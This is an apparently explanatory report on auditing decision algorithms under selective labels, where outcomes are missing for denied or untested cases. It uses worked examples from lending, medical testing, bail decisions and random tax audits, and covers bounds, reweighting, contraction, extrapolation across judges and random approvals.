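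A lender will normally use any fact that it knows helps to predict default when deciding whom to approve, which disqualifies that fact as a shadow variable. A weak shadow variable is not much use either. In one of Bücker's simulations with 8,000 cases, the method failed to put limits on the influence of unrecorded information in 93% of runs.

Doctors forecasting recovery from brain injury may also rely on bedside observations that nobody records. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses experts' guesses for the missing outcomes.

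### How much riskier could the denied applicants be?

A sensitivity analysis lets denied applicants differ in risk from approved ones with the same facts, up to a limit. In the version by Rambachan and colleagues, the auditor chooses two multiples, written with the Greek letter gamma, and assumes that

Γ(low) × m(X) ≤ P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X) ≤ Γ(high) × m(X)

This is selection on recorded facts when both multiples are 1, and it gives the worst-case bounds when they are as far apart as is arithmetically possible.

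In the loan book, approved loans contribute 300 defaults and denied applicants contribute 480 defaults times the multiple. If denied applicants default at between one and two times the rate of approved ones in their band, the overall default rate is between 7.8% and 12.6%, a far narrower range than 3% to 43%. In the two histories given at the start, 8% and 40% of denied applicants default. Within the same band, they would have to be only two-thirds as risky as approved applicants to reach 8%, and 3.3 times as risky to reach 40%.

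The assumed risk of denied applicants affects the comparison with the algorithm less than it affects the default rate. Doubling that risk raises r from 3% to 6%, which is still well below 15%. The officers do better than the algorithm only if the applicants they denied in band one were more than five times as risky as those they approved there. An auditor who finds that implausible can favour the algorithm without choosing an exact multiple.

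Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. The researchers used the funded loans to build a score that predicted default, then estimated how well it would perform on all applications. The ranking measure used in the ECG study was 0.637 if funded and unfunded applications with the same facts were equally risky. If the unfunded ones could be up to 1.5 times as risky, it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, so even a modest departure from the assumption leaves the auditor unsure whether the score is poor or fairly good.

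The score's prediction error was 24.2% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it, assuming that unfunded applicants were as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded facts. The gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. The score ranked applicants about equally well in both groups, so the disparity depends on the measure of accuracy as well as on the assumed difference in risk.

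The choice of multiple also affects who gets a loan. The researchers built a second score that allowed for unfunded applications being up to twice as risky. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of them.

In these calculations the lower multiple was always 1, which assumes that unfunded applicants were never safer than funded ones with the same recorded facts. That is plausible for applicants the bank rejected, but less so for those who declined the bank's offer, since someone with a better offer from a competitor may well be a safer borrower. An auditor could allow for this by setting the lower multiple below 1, which would widen the range.

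Other records, such as the repayments on other credit that *How Costly is Noise?* used, can help to justify a multiple. Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn such a proxy into bounds by assuming that it matches the true outcome as often for denied cases as for approved ones. Suppose that in band two, the outcome on a credit card (default or repayment) matches the outcome on the loan for 90% of approved borrowers, and that 20% of denied applicants default on a card. The two outcomes would then differ for 10% of denied applicants, so between 10% and 30% of them would have defaulted on the loan. The default rate among approved borrowers is 15%, so the multiple is between 0.67 and 2.

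### Cut-offs that leave nobody to compare

Overlap weakens as approvals become rarer. If the officers had approved only 100 of the 4,000 applicants in band two, each of those loans would count 40 times, and one extra default would raise the estimate for the whole population by 0.4 points. A standard measure of this loss of precision, which Bücker uses, is the effective sample size, defined as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the loan book as first described, the 6,000 approved loans are equivalent to about 4,300 equally weighted ones. With only 100 approvals in band two, the 5,100 approved loans would be equivalent to about 600.

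The algorithm approves everyone in band one and no one in band two. If the lender adopts it and band one continues to default at 3%, the records will contain 180 defaults among 6,000 loans. Band two will have no loans to reweight, and its weight, 1/e(X), will be undefined because e(X) is zero. Software may still report a default rate for all applicants. Dividing the 180 defaults by all 10,000 applicants gives 1.8%, which assumes that everyone in band two would have repaid. Dividing by the 6,000 loans gives 3%, which assumes that band two is no riskier than band one. The records are consistent with any rate from 1.8% to 41.8%, the rate if everyone in band two would have defaulted.

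A prediction model can extend a trend from band one into band two, but the records contain nothing to check its predictions there against. It is more honest to report results only for the kinds of applicant the lender still approves, and to say how many others the audit leaves out.

Hospitals can have the same problem. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that doctors often follow a threshold, testing only patients who have the symptoms that justify a test. The more sharply such a rule divides patients, the fewer tested patients resemble the untested ones.

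The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Officers who use their own judgement approve a few people of almost every kind, which provides overlap, but they probably act on information that isn't in the file. A program that decides only from the file satisfies selection on recorded facts, provided the lender keeps every fact the program used. But programs usually apply a cut-off, and there are no outcomes for applicants beyond it. If the lender replaced its officers with the algorithm, the main objection to these corrections would no longer apply, but the lender would lose the data they need in band two.

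### How lenders fill in the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders have tried many kinds of reject inference. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. Another uses a model trained on accepted applicants to score the rejected ones, and labels those above a threshold as defaulters. Parcelling sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assigns defaults within each band at a rate the analyst chooses, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants. Choosing that rate amounts to picking one multiple in the sensitivity analysis and treating it as known.

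Testing these methods requires the true outcomes of people a lender would normally reject. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had them for small loans in Spain because the lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 applications at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. Among 39,579 loans approved in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random ones. Monedo had in the past accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of those it normally rejected would have been bad, about twice the rate among those it accepted. Adjusting for recorded facts would remove some of that difference, so this ratio is not the kind of multiple used above.

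In one experiment, the researchers used only the records a lender would normally have to estimate how well a credit score would perform, then compared each estimate with the score's performance on the random loans. The table gives the typical error for the ranking measure used in the Australian study and for the bad rate, which is the share of bad loans among the 20% to 40% of applicants the score rates safest.

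| Method of evaluation | Error in the ranking measure | Error in the bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | not available | 11.7 points |
| Outcomes drawn from existing risk scores | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Reweighting barely helped, probably because overlap was poor. Monedo approved loans automatically, and its rejected applicants often looked unlike anyone it had accepted. The doubly robust estimator did worst. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute its errors partly to the changes they had to make to use it for credit scoring and partly to the 2,409 facts recorded for each applicant, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform with fewer facts per applicant.

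The researchers' own method, a form of outcome prediction, was the most accurate. It takes each rejected applicant's probability of default from an existing score, uses that probability to draw a good or bad outcome at random, calculates the performance measure, and averages the results over many repetitions. The method suited Monedo because approvals there were automatic, so no officer was adding unrecorded judgements. In a simulation, the method became less accurate as people increasingly overrode the score using a hidden fact, but it was still more accurate than ignoring the rejected applicants.

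Reject inference improved the credit scores themselves much less. The best method, also the researchers' own, reduced the bad rate among the safest applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. It labelled only rejected applicants who were not too different from accepted ones and whose outcomes the model predicted with confidence. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad raised the bad rate to 31.4%. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that the better credit score would increase a lender's return by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent, and that using better evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept would increase it by up to 5.7 cents.

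Prediction can also correct comparisons between groups. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, used 7,414 applications to the same Australian bank to build a simulation in which they knew every applicant's outcome. When they tested credit scores only on funded applicants, the gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest looked smaller than it was among all applicants, and several of the scores looked more accurate than they were. Models that used predicted outcomes for unfunded applicants had smaller gaps at similar accuracy. The simulation generated approvals and defaults from recorded facts alone, so the assumption of selection on recorded facts was true by construction. The results are evidence of what prediction can do when that assumption is true, but they do not establish whether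 it was true at the bank.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Medical records often don't show that an outcome is missing. Chang and Wiens cite several studies that define a patient with no test result as free of the disease. The same rule would count all 4,000 denied applicants in the loan book as having repaid, which would give a default rate of 3%, the lowest rate consistent with the records.

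The error is worse if doctors test some groups less than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick men but only 50 of the sick women. With a perfect test, the recorded rates are 8% for men and 5% for women. Software trained on these records will predict a lower risk for women and may recommend fewer tests for them. An audit that uses the same records will confirm the software's predictions, because it will count the decision not to test each of the other 50 sick women as correct. Chang and Wiens call this pattern "disparate censorship" and give heart disease in women as an example of undertesting.

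An auditor should therefore find out how a file records untested patients before calculating anything from it. If the file shows who had a test, the auditor can change the "healthy" entries for untested patients back to missing and apply the corrections described above. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell untested patients from those who tested healthy, and so cannot calculate how wide the bounds should be.

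Chang and Wiens propose a training method that first fits a model to the tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's chance of illness. It then adjusts the model, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. In simulations and in a sepsis task built from real hospital records, the method reduced differences in performance between groups while ranking patients about as well as competing methods. It relies on the recorded facts being enough to predict the illness, and it cannot learn about kinds of patient whom doctors never test.

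## Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Corrections based on the file fail when loan officers act on information that isn't in it, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. An auditor can sometimes overcome this problem if several people decide the same kind of case, some approve more readily than others, and chance determines who gets which case. A decision-maker's leniency is the share of comparable cases they approve. A lenient officer may lend to an applicant whom a strict one would have refused, and so create a repayment record.

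Suppose a second lender assigns its applications to loan officers at random. A lenient officer receives 1,000 and approves 800, of which 48 default. A strict officer receives another 1,000 and approves 600, of which 24 default. Apart from chance differences, the two sets of applications are alike in everything that affects repayment, including facts that nobody recorded.

That is enough to compare the two officers. The lenient one made 24 more false approvals, but also made 752 sound loans to the strict officer's 576. Because applicants were assigned at random, both officers had about the same number of sound applicants. The lenient officer therefore made about 176 fewer false denials, although we don't know either officer's total. The lenient officer's decisions did less harm if the cost ratio ℓ is above 24/176, or about 0.14. Without random assignment, the strict officer might have made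 fewer sound loans because of having worse applicants.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses the same idea to compare an algorithm with people. The auditor starts with the lenient officer's 800 loans, because these have outcomes, and has the algorithm rank them by risk using only the application forms. The auditor then removes the 200 ranked riskiest, as if the lender had denied them. This leaves 600 approvals out of 1,000, the same rate as the strict officer's. If 30 of the 200 defaulted, 18 defaults remain, compared with the strict officer's 24.

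The name "contraction" refers to this shrinking of the lenient officer's approvals. At the same approval rate, the contracted set has six fewer false approvals than the strict officer's set. It also has 582 sound loans instead of 576, which means six fewer false denials, so the algorithm does better however the two errors are weighted. Every default in the calculation was observed, even though the strict officer would probably have turned away some of the 600 borrowers.

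But a difference of six defaults could easily be luck. With 1,000 applications per officer, chance alone would typically move the difference by about six in either direction. With 10,000 each and the same rates, the difference would be 60 and the typical chance variation about 20, which would be fairly convincing.

The 18 defaults also result from the decisions of the lenient officer and the algorithm combined. The officer had already denied 200 people, so the algorithm could not approve them. Suppose that, working alone on all 1,000 applications, the algorithm would have approved 50 of those people in place of 50 borrowers, three of whom defaulted. Its 600 approvals would then include 15 known defaults and up to 50 unknown ones, and it would do worse than the strict officer if more than nine of the 50 people defaulted. An auditor should therefore count how many of the lenient officer's denials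 the algorithm would have approved. If there are very few, contraction comes close to testing the algorithm alone. Otherwise, it tests the algorithm as a second filter after a lenient person has refused the worst cases.

Contraction cannot evaluate an approval rate above the lenient officer's 80%, since it only removes approvals.

### Bail judges in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, the five researchers who proposed contraction, also carried out the best-known study of this kind. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) examined 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date, the only risk that New York law allowed bail judges to consider. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date, so its headline figures for New York crime are about failure to appear.

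Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have misjudged how risky these defendants were, or they may have known the risk and been reluctant to jail anyone. Comparing lenient and strict judges helps distinguish the two explanations. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did, stricter judges would start by jailing the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released.

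Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency and found that stricter judges did not simply select the riskiest defendants for their additional detentions. The second most lenient group detained more people than the most lenient group. It could have made all of these additional detentions by jailing everyone in the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there. The rest were of people with lower predicted risk. The table shows the consequences, with the most lenient fifth of judges as the baseline.

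| | Increase in the jailing rate | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same reduction in crime | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

These results need no guesses about people in jail, because the algorithm only adds detentions to those of the lenient judges.

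The study's most quoted results do need such guesses. They come from a simulation that ranks all defendants by predicted risk, which means releasing some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed (filled in) these people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar recorded facts. The simulated policy reduced crime by 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailed 41.8% fewer people with no increase in crime. These figures are from the text of the 2017 working paper. Its abstract has 24.8% and 42.0%, and the abstract of the 2018 journal version has 24.7% and 41.9%. The discrepancies are too small to matter, but unlike the figures in the table, all of these figures depend on assuming selection on recorded facts.

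The researchers say their findings are similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges knew that wasn't in the file. They also trained a second model to predict, from the file, whether a judge would release each defendant. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release, highest first, worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

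This finding partly supports the imputation, because it suggests that judges often choose between defendants with the same file for reasons unrelated to risk. But judges could still have some useful private knowledge, even if the noise in their decisions outweighs it, and then the imputed outcomes would be somewhat wrong.

### Extending the trend to full approval

Contraction compares systems only at approval rates that somebody has used. To estimate the default rate among all applicants, an auditor also needs to know about the people whom even the most lenient officer refuses. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, estimate a similar rate for defendants by extrapolation. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigns cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people this judge releases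 is close to the rate for all defendants. Their data included no such judge, so they estimated the rate by extending the trend between release rates and misconduct rates across the judges they observed.

Suppose the second lender has a third officer, who approves 70% of applications. The table extends the trend in the three officers' default rates as a straight line.

| Approval rate | Default rate among approved loans | Defaults per 1,000 applications |
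|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 24 |
| 70% | 5% | 35 |
| 80% | 6% | 48 |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 8% | 80 |

Knowing that 80 of every 1,000 applicants would default, the auditor can work out how many of the strict officer's denials were false. That officer approved 24 of the 80, so the other 56 were among the 400 people denied. The remaining 344 denials were false, and adding the 24 approved defaulters brings the officer's mistakes to 368. The auditor needs no credit scores or other facts about the applicants to calculate this.

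The estimate assumes that the line stays straight between 80% and 100% approval, where there are no observations. The line implies that the 200 people the most lenient officer refused would have defaulted at a rate of 16%. If they would have defaulted at 40% instead, the default rate at full approval would be 12.8%, and the three officers' records would be the same. Without any assumption about the line's shape, the default rate at full approval could be anywhere from 4.8% to 24.8%.

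The 2024 manuscript of the study by Arnold and colleagues shows how much the shape can matter in practice. It covers 567,687 cases in New York City and 265 judges, some of whom released 85% or more of their defendants. The researchers wanted to test whether a risk score gives Black defendants higher scores than white defendants who would behave the same way if released. For this they needed several averages over all defendants, including the misconduct rate and the share who both had a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. They calculated each average among the people each judge released, then used the trend across judges to estimate what the average would be if everyone were released. They had developed this approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), where they estimated misconduct risk separately by race.

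A conventional score, fitted only to released defendants, put the predicted risk of Black defendants 2.5 percentage points above that of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Refitting the score with the extrapolated averages reduced its average squared error over all defendants by about 12.5%. That error was calculated from the same averages, so the estimated improvement depends on how accurate the extrapolation is.

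The manuscript repeats the analysis with three shapes of trend, including a quadratic curve and a local fit, which is a line that relies mainly on the most lenient judges.

| Shape of the trend | Racial gap in the conventional score | Racial gap in the refitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Local fit | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Quadratic | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |

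The shape hardly affects the gap in the conventional score, but the gap in the refitted score is twice as large with the quadratic as with the straight line. Some of that difference may be chance, since the 4.2 estimate has a standard error of 1.3. An auditor who reports only one shape hides this uncertainty, and if the verdict changes with the shape, the audit is still inconclusive.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

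Extrapolation can also test individual review directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of its recommendations to release. The researchers defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

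A judge might override the algorithm because they disagree with it about who is dangerous, or because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To isolate the first reason, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, it compares a judge who releases 80% of defendants with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient or strict they were.

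The judges had detained some of the people in that low-scoring 80%, so those people's outcomes were missing. The researchers estimated them by extrapolating within the group. They plotted the share of the group that each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to where a judge would release the whole group. They repeated this at other cut-offs to cover the full range of judges. Extrapolating within low-risk groups is safer than extrapolating over all defendants because the line doesn't have to be extended as far. At the lower scores, at least one judge generally released everybody.

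By this measure, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6.

The extrapolated misconduct rate for releasing all defendants is also surprising, because at 14.7% it was lower than the 15.9% among those whom judges actually released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. That 9% is imprecise, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would change the 9% by about six points. Releasing everyone would still have increased misconduct, from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants,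 in return for releasing another 17 people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight a case of misconduct is given relative to a detention.

The 90% finding holds up better. Worst-case bounds that ignored the assignment of judges would have been too wide to be useful, allowing anything from 0% to 98% of judges to do worse than the algorithm. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, which matters because arrests depend partly on the police, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

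Judges who performed well in the earlier half of their cases tended to perform well in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so luck does not explain the differences between judges either. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to say reliably who belonged to the 10%. Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a low override rate is not a sign of skill. Experience did not predict performance, though former police officers tended to do worse.

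The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The better judges outperformed models trained to imitate their decisions, while the weaker ones did worse than their models. The New York result, in which the imitation beat the judges, may therefore be an average across a group that includes some people with valuable private knowledge. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race.

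These judges had little chance to learn anything that was not on paper. They usually decided before the hearing, a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who examines a patient, or a loan officer who spends an hour with an applicant, may have more to add. Because all the judges saw the algorithm's advice, the study does not measure how that advice changed their decisions. Measuring that requires a trial like the one in Wisconsin.

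### When lenient and strict people differ in other ways

Courts rarely assign cases by lottery. In New York, a supervising judge sets the schedule, and judges can ask for particular days or shifts. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared judges only with others who worked in the same courtroom and shift, on the same day of the week, in the same month and year. Within those groups, they tested whether lenient and strict judges received defendants who differed in age, sex, race, charge or criminal record. The differences were small, and differences at least that large would arise about 12% of the time if assignment were random. This suggests that the judges received similar defendants as far as the records show, but the test cannot detect differences in characteristics that were not recorded.

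Banks are more likely to fail such a test, because a manager may send difficult applications to the most experienced officers. Suppose the lenient officer's applicants were a quarter less likely to default than the strict officer's. The 18 defaults left after contraction would then correspond to 24 among the strict officer's applicants, and the algorithm's entire advantage would come from easier cases. An auditor should first find out how the organisation actually allocated its cases, and then compare only decision-makers whose cases came from the same pool.

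Decision-makers may also affect outcomes in ways other than approval. If the lenient officer calls borrowers who fall behind, fewer of them will default, and an audit that uses contraction will attribute the effect of those calls to the algorithm. The bail studies assume that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release. Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges were much more likely to require treatment for drug use or mental health counselling as a condition of release. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is due to the treatment.

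Researchers often also assume that lenient and strict people rank cases alike, so the lenient ones approve everyone the strict ones would, and others too. Comparing 18 defaults with 24 does not require this assumption. But if the lenient officer had 200 more approvals and 24 more defaults than the strict one, an auditor would need it to conclude that the extra group defaults at 12%. If the lenient officer would have refused some people the strict one approved, the 200 is a net figure, and 12% is not the default rate of any actual group of borrowers.

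Evidence from the mid-Atlantic city suggests that judges do not rank cases alike. If they did, and ranked them reasonably well, more lenient judges would release riskier people and have higher misconduct rates among the people they released. Angelova and colleagues found no such increase. Judges with similar release rates also had quite different misconduct rates, although chance accounts for part of that variation.

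Extrapolation can still work despite this disagreement, because a judge's ranking makes no difference once the judge releases everybody. It fails if the more lenient decision-makers are also more skilled. Suppose 8% of all loan applicants would default. Strict officers approve 60% of applicants at random, so 8% of their loans default. Lenient officers approve 80% but choose well, and 6% of their loans default. A straight line through these two points gives a default rate of 4% at full approval, half the true rate. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which suggests that skill did not rise with leniency there. But their measure of skill itself comes from the extrapolation, so the check is not fully independent.

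Finally, the comparison works only if some officer is lenient towards each kind of case. An officer who approves 95% of applications may still refuse every applicant with a recent bankruptcy. If all the other officers do too, their differences in leniency provide no evidence about how those applicants would repay. Even where officers disagree, the extrapolation can depend heavily on the few who approve the most, and an unusual year for one of them may shift the result. If the lender replaces all its officers with one program that applies the same standard to every application, it stops producing this evidence.

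## Approving some cases at random to see what denial hides

A lender can recover some of the missing evidence by approving a few applicants it would otherwise deny, even after it has replaced its officers with a program. If it picks these applicants at random, they differ only by chance from those it still denies, even in what the officers learned from interviews and never wrote down. The auditor then doesn't need a theory of why the officers denied applicants.

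In the loan book, the choice between the officers and the algorithm depends on 1,000 applicants whom the officers denied and the algorithm would approve. Suppose the lender draws 200 of them at random and lends to them on its usual terms, and 20 default. The estimated default rate for all 1,000, r, is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%. The algorithm does better if r is below 15%, and the interval is just below that. With ℓ = 1, the algorithm's share of wrong decisions is an estimated 1 percentage point lower than the officers', with an interval from 1.7 points lower to almost no difference. Without the random loans, the range was from 3 points lower to 17 points higher.

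The random loans also show how much the officers knew. The estimate of r from the recorded facts alone was 3%, but the actual rate was 10%. The denied applicants were therefore about 3.3 times as risky as approved ones with similar forms, so the officers' private impressions did contain some information about risk. To justify the denials, though, these applicants would have had to be five times as risky.

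The gap between the two rates is still uncertain because the 15% is also an estimate, based on 1,000 loans. An interval for the gap that allows for chance in both rates runs from about zero to 9 or 10 points. The loans should also date from the same period, because otherwise a recession could explain the gap.

The lender should draw cases for random approval only after an officer has recorded a denial, because officers who know a case is in the draw may decide it differently. Staff who know which loans were approved at random may also chase late payments more or less vigorously.

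### How many loans to approve, and what they cost

The exercise led to 20 defaults, which raised the lender's total from 300 to 320, and gave loans to 180 people who repaid them. If ℓ is above 20/180, or about 0.11, lending to these 200 people did less harm than denying them all.

If r is 10%, the lender would make the same number of loans after switching to the algorithm, with 50 fewer defaults in every 10,000 applications. This reduction would offset its 20 defaults within 4,000 applications. If r is 14.9%, that would take 200,000 applications.

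The lender was somewhat lucky to get a clear answer from 200 loans. If the true rate is 10%, the whole interval falls below 15% in only about 56% of samples that size. The table shows roughly how many random approvals give an 80% chance of a clear answer, treating the 15% as exact.

| True default rate | Random approvals needed | Expected defaults among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 4 |
| 10% | 360 | 36 |
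| 12% | 1,050 | 126 |
| 25% | 110 | 28 |

If the true rate is 12%, getting a clear answer would require more applicants than the group contains. But a wrong choice would then lead to only 30 defaults per 10,000 applications, so the lender can accept the uncertainty. A lender that has no estimate of r could start with about 100 loans and continue only if the answer is unclear. It should set the stopping rule beforehand, because an auditor who recalculates the interval after every repayment and stops at the first clear result will be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

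### Where to place the random approvals and how to weight them

If the lender had spread its 200 random approvals over all 4,000 denied applicants, only about 50 would have gone to the disputed group. Five defaults among 50 loans give an interval of 4% to 21% for the default rate, which is too wide to settle the dispute. The other 150 loans would have gone to people whom both the officers and the algorithm refuse, and would probably have led to more defaults.

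An auditor who also wants to know the default rate among all applicants does need some loans to those people. Suppose the lender approves 20% of the disputed 1,000, as before, and 2% of the other 3,000. That adds 60 loans, of which 18 default. Each loan in the disputed group represents 5 applicants and each of the others represents 50, so the estimated number of defaults among all denied applicants is

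20 × 5 + 18 × 50 = 1,000

Adding the 300 defaults among approved loans gives an estimated default rate of 13% for all 10,000 applicants, give or take about 3.5 points. The records alone were consistent with any rate from 3% to 43%. Without the weights, the 38 defaults in 260 random loans would suggest a rate of 14.6% among denied applicants, compared with the weighted estimate of 25%.

This is the reweighting formula used earlier to correct for selection, but the lender now sets the chance of approval, e(X), and therefore knows it exactly. The formula's two assumptions, overlap and selection on recorded facts, hold by design.

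### Systems that learn only from their own approvals

Random approvals matter even more when a lender retrains its software on the results of the software's own decisions. Retraining can correct false approvals because they appear in the new data as defaults, but false denials go uncorrected because the data doesn't show that those applicants would have repaid.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that such a system can stay wrong indefinitely if it starts out too strict and always applies a fixed cut-off. Many learning methods change a model's decisions only if it made errors on its training data, and a strict lender may find no errors because everyone it approved repaid. If each retraining has at most a 1% chance of approving anyone the previous version would have denied, the probability that the system is still wrong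 after ten retrainings is at least 89%, however many loans it has made.

The researchers also simulated a bank that uses US credit scores and needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank lends to everyone above an initial cut-off, fits a model to the repayments, and uses the model for later decisions. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the later decisions were essentially useless however much data the bank had. A lower initial cut-off could lead to nearly optimal decisions, though the bank would have no outcomes for applicants below the cut-off to confirm this.

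The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval, which Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy. The chance can be small, and a fixed schedule, such as approving every hundredth applicant, can replace the random draw. For lending, they suggest approving everyone the current model strongly expects to repay and randomising among the rest, because refusing apparently sound borrowers at random would be wasteful. Insurers have a similar problem if they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that what they learn about fraud may then never converge on the truth, and proposes a partly random rule that still favours suspicious claims.

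Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, derives how long a lender should experiment with a kind of applicant that looks unprofitable. The best policy weighs the cost of learning against later profit. In the simplest version, all applicants look alike, a repaid loan earns 1 − c, and a default costs c, so lending is profitable if the share who repay is above c.

Suppose c is 0.8, and the lender estimates a repayment rate of 75% from experience equivalent to four loans. The next loan loses 0.05 on average. But there is a 60% chance that this borrower and the next will both repay, which would raise the estimate to 83% and make every later loan profitable on average. If the lender values each loan 1% less than the one before, the chance of those later profits is worth about 1.96, or roughly 40 times the expected loss. If the 75% estimate came from 400 loans, one or two more repayments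 would hardly change it, and the lender should stop lending. The best policy is a cut-off that starts lenient and tightens towards c as outcomes accumulate. A lender with several distinct kinds of applicant runs a separate policy for each.

The drawback for an auditor is that the lender may stop lending for good after an unlucky run of defaults, because its estimate can't recover without new loans. An earlier workshop paper, Wei (2020), *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, shows that permanent stopping depends on valuing later loans less than earlier ones. A lender that cared only about its average return over an unlimited future would always keep some chance of approval. Wei's model also assumes that the repayment rate never changes, but in practice it may, and a lender that has stopped lending would not find out.

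A lender that relies on outcome monitoring should therefore keep approving a small random share of the applicants its algorithm would deny. If the algorithm would deny 4,000 of every 10,000 applicants and a quarter of those would default, approving 1% of the 4,000 adds about ten defaults per 10,000 applications. After 50,000 applications, the lender would have 200 outcomes, enough to place the default rate among applicants the algorithm would deny between roughly 20% and 31%.

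### Random tax audits

A tax authority learns whether a return is accurate only by examining it, so an examination here corresponds to an approval. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly examines returns that look likely to bring in money. Its National Research Program, which began with returns for 2001, instead draws returns at random within groups defined by characteristics such as income, self-employment and tax credits. Examiners check these returns almost line by line.

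The IRS uses the results of its random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train the model that scores returns for ordinary audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS does not train that model on the ordinary audits. This keeps the IRS from learning only about the kinds of taxpayer it already suspects.

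Henderson and colleagues, who include IRS staff, tested whether a single set of examinations could both raise money and measure underpayment. They treated the random examinations from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated different ways of choosing among them. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment did well on revenue without any random selection, but it gave a badly biased estimate of underpayment among all taxpayers. Choosing even a small share at random greatly reduced the bias.

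The researchers' own method sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment and draws more often from the higher bands. Every return has a known chance of selection, which determines its weight in the estimate. The method raised about as much revenue as the alternatives. Its estimate is unbiased but varies more from one sample to the next.

The IRS's random sample of tax returns has shrunk. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts it at about 45,000 returns for 2001, 14,200 for 2015, 3,400 for 2016 and 1,500 for 2020. It rose to 4,000 for 2021, but only 1,500 came from a sample in which every return could be chosen. The IRS picked the other 2,500 because models predicted a large change in the tax owed. In a simple random sample, a cut from 14,200 to 1,500 roughly triples the margin of error.

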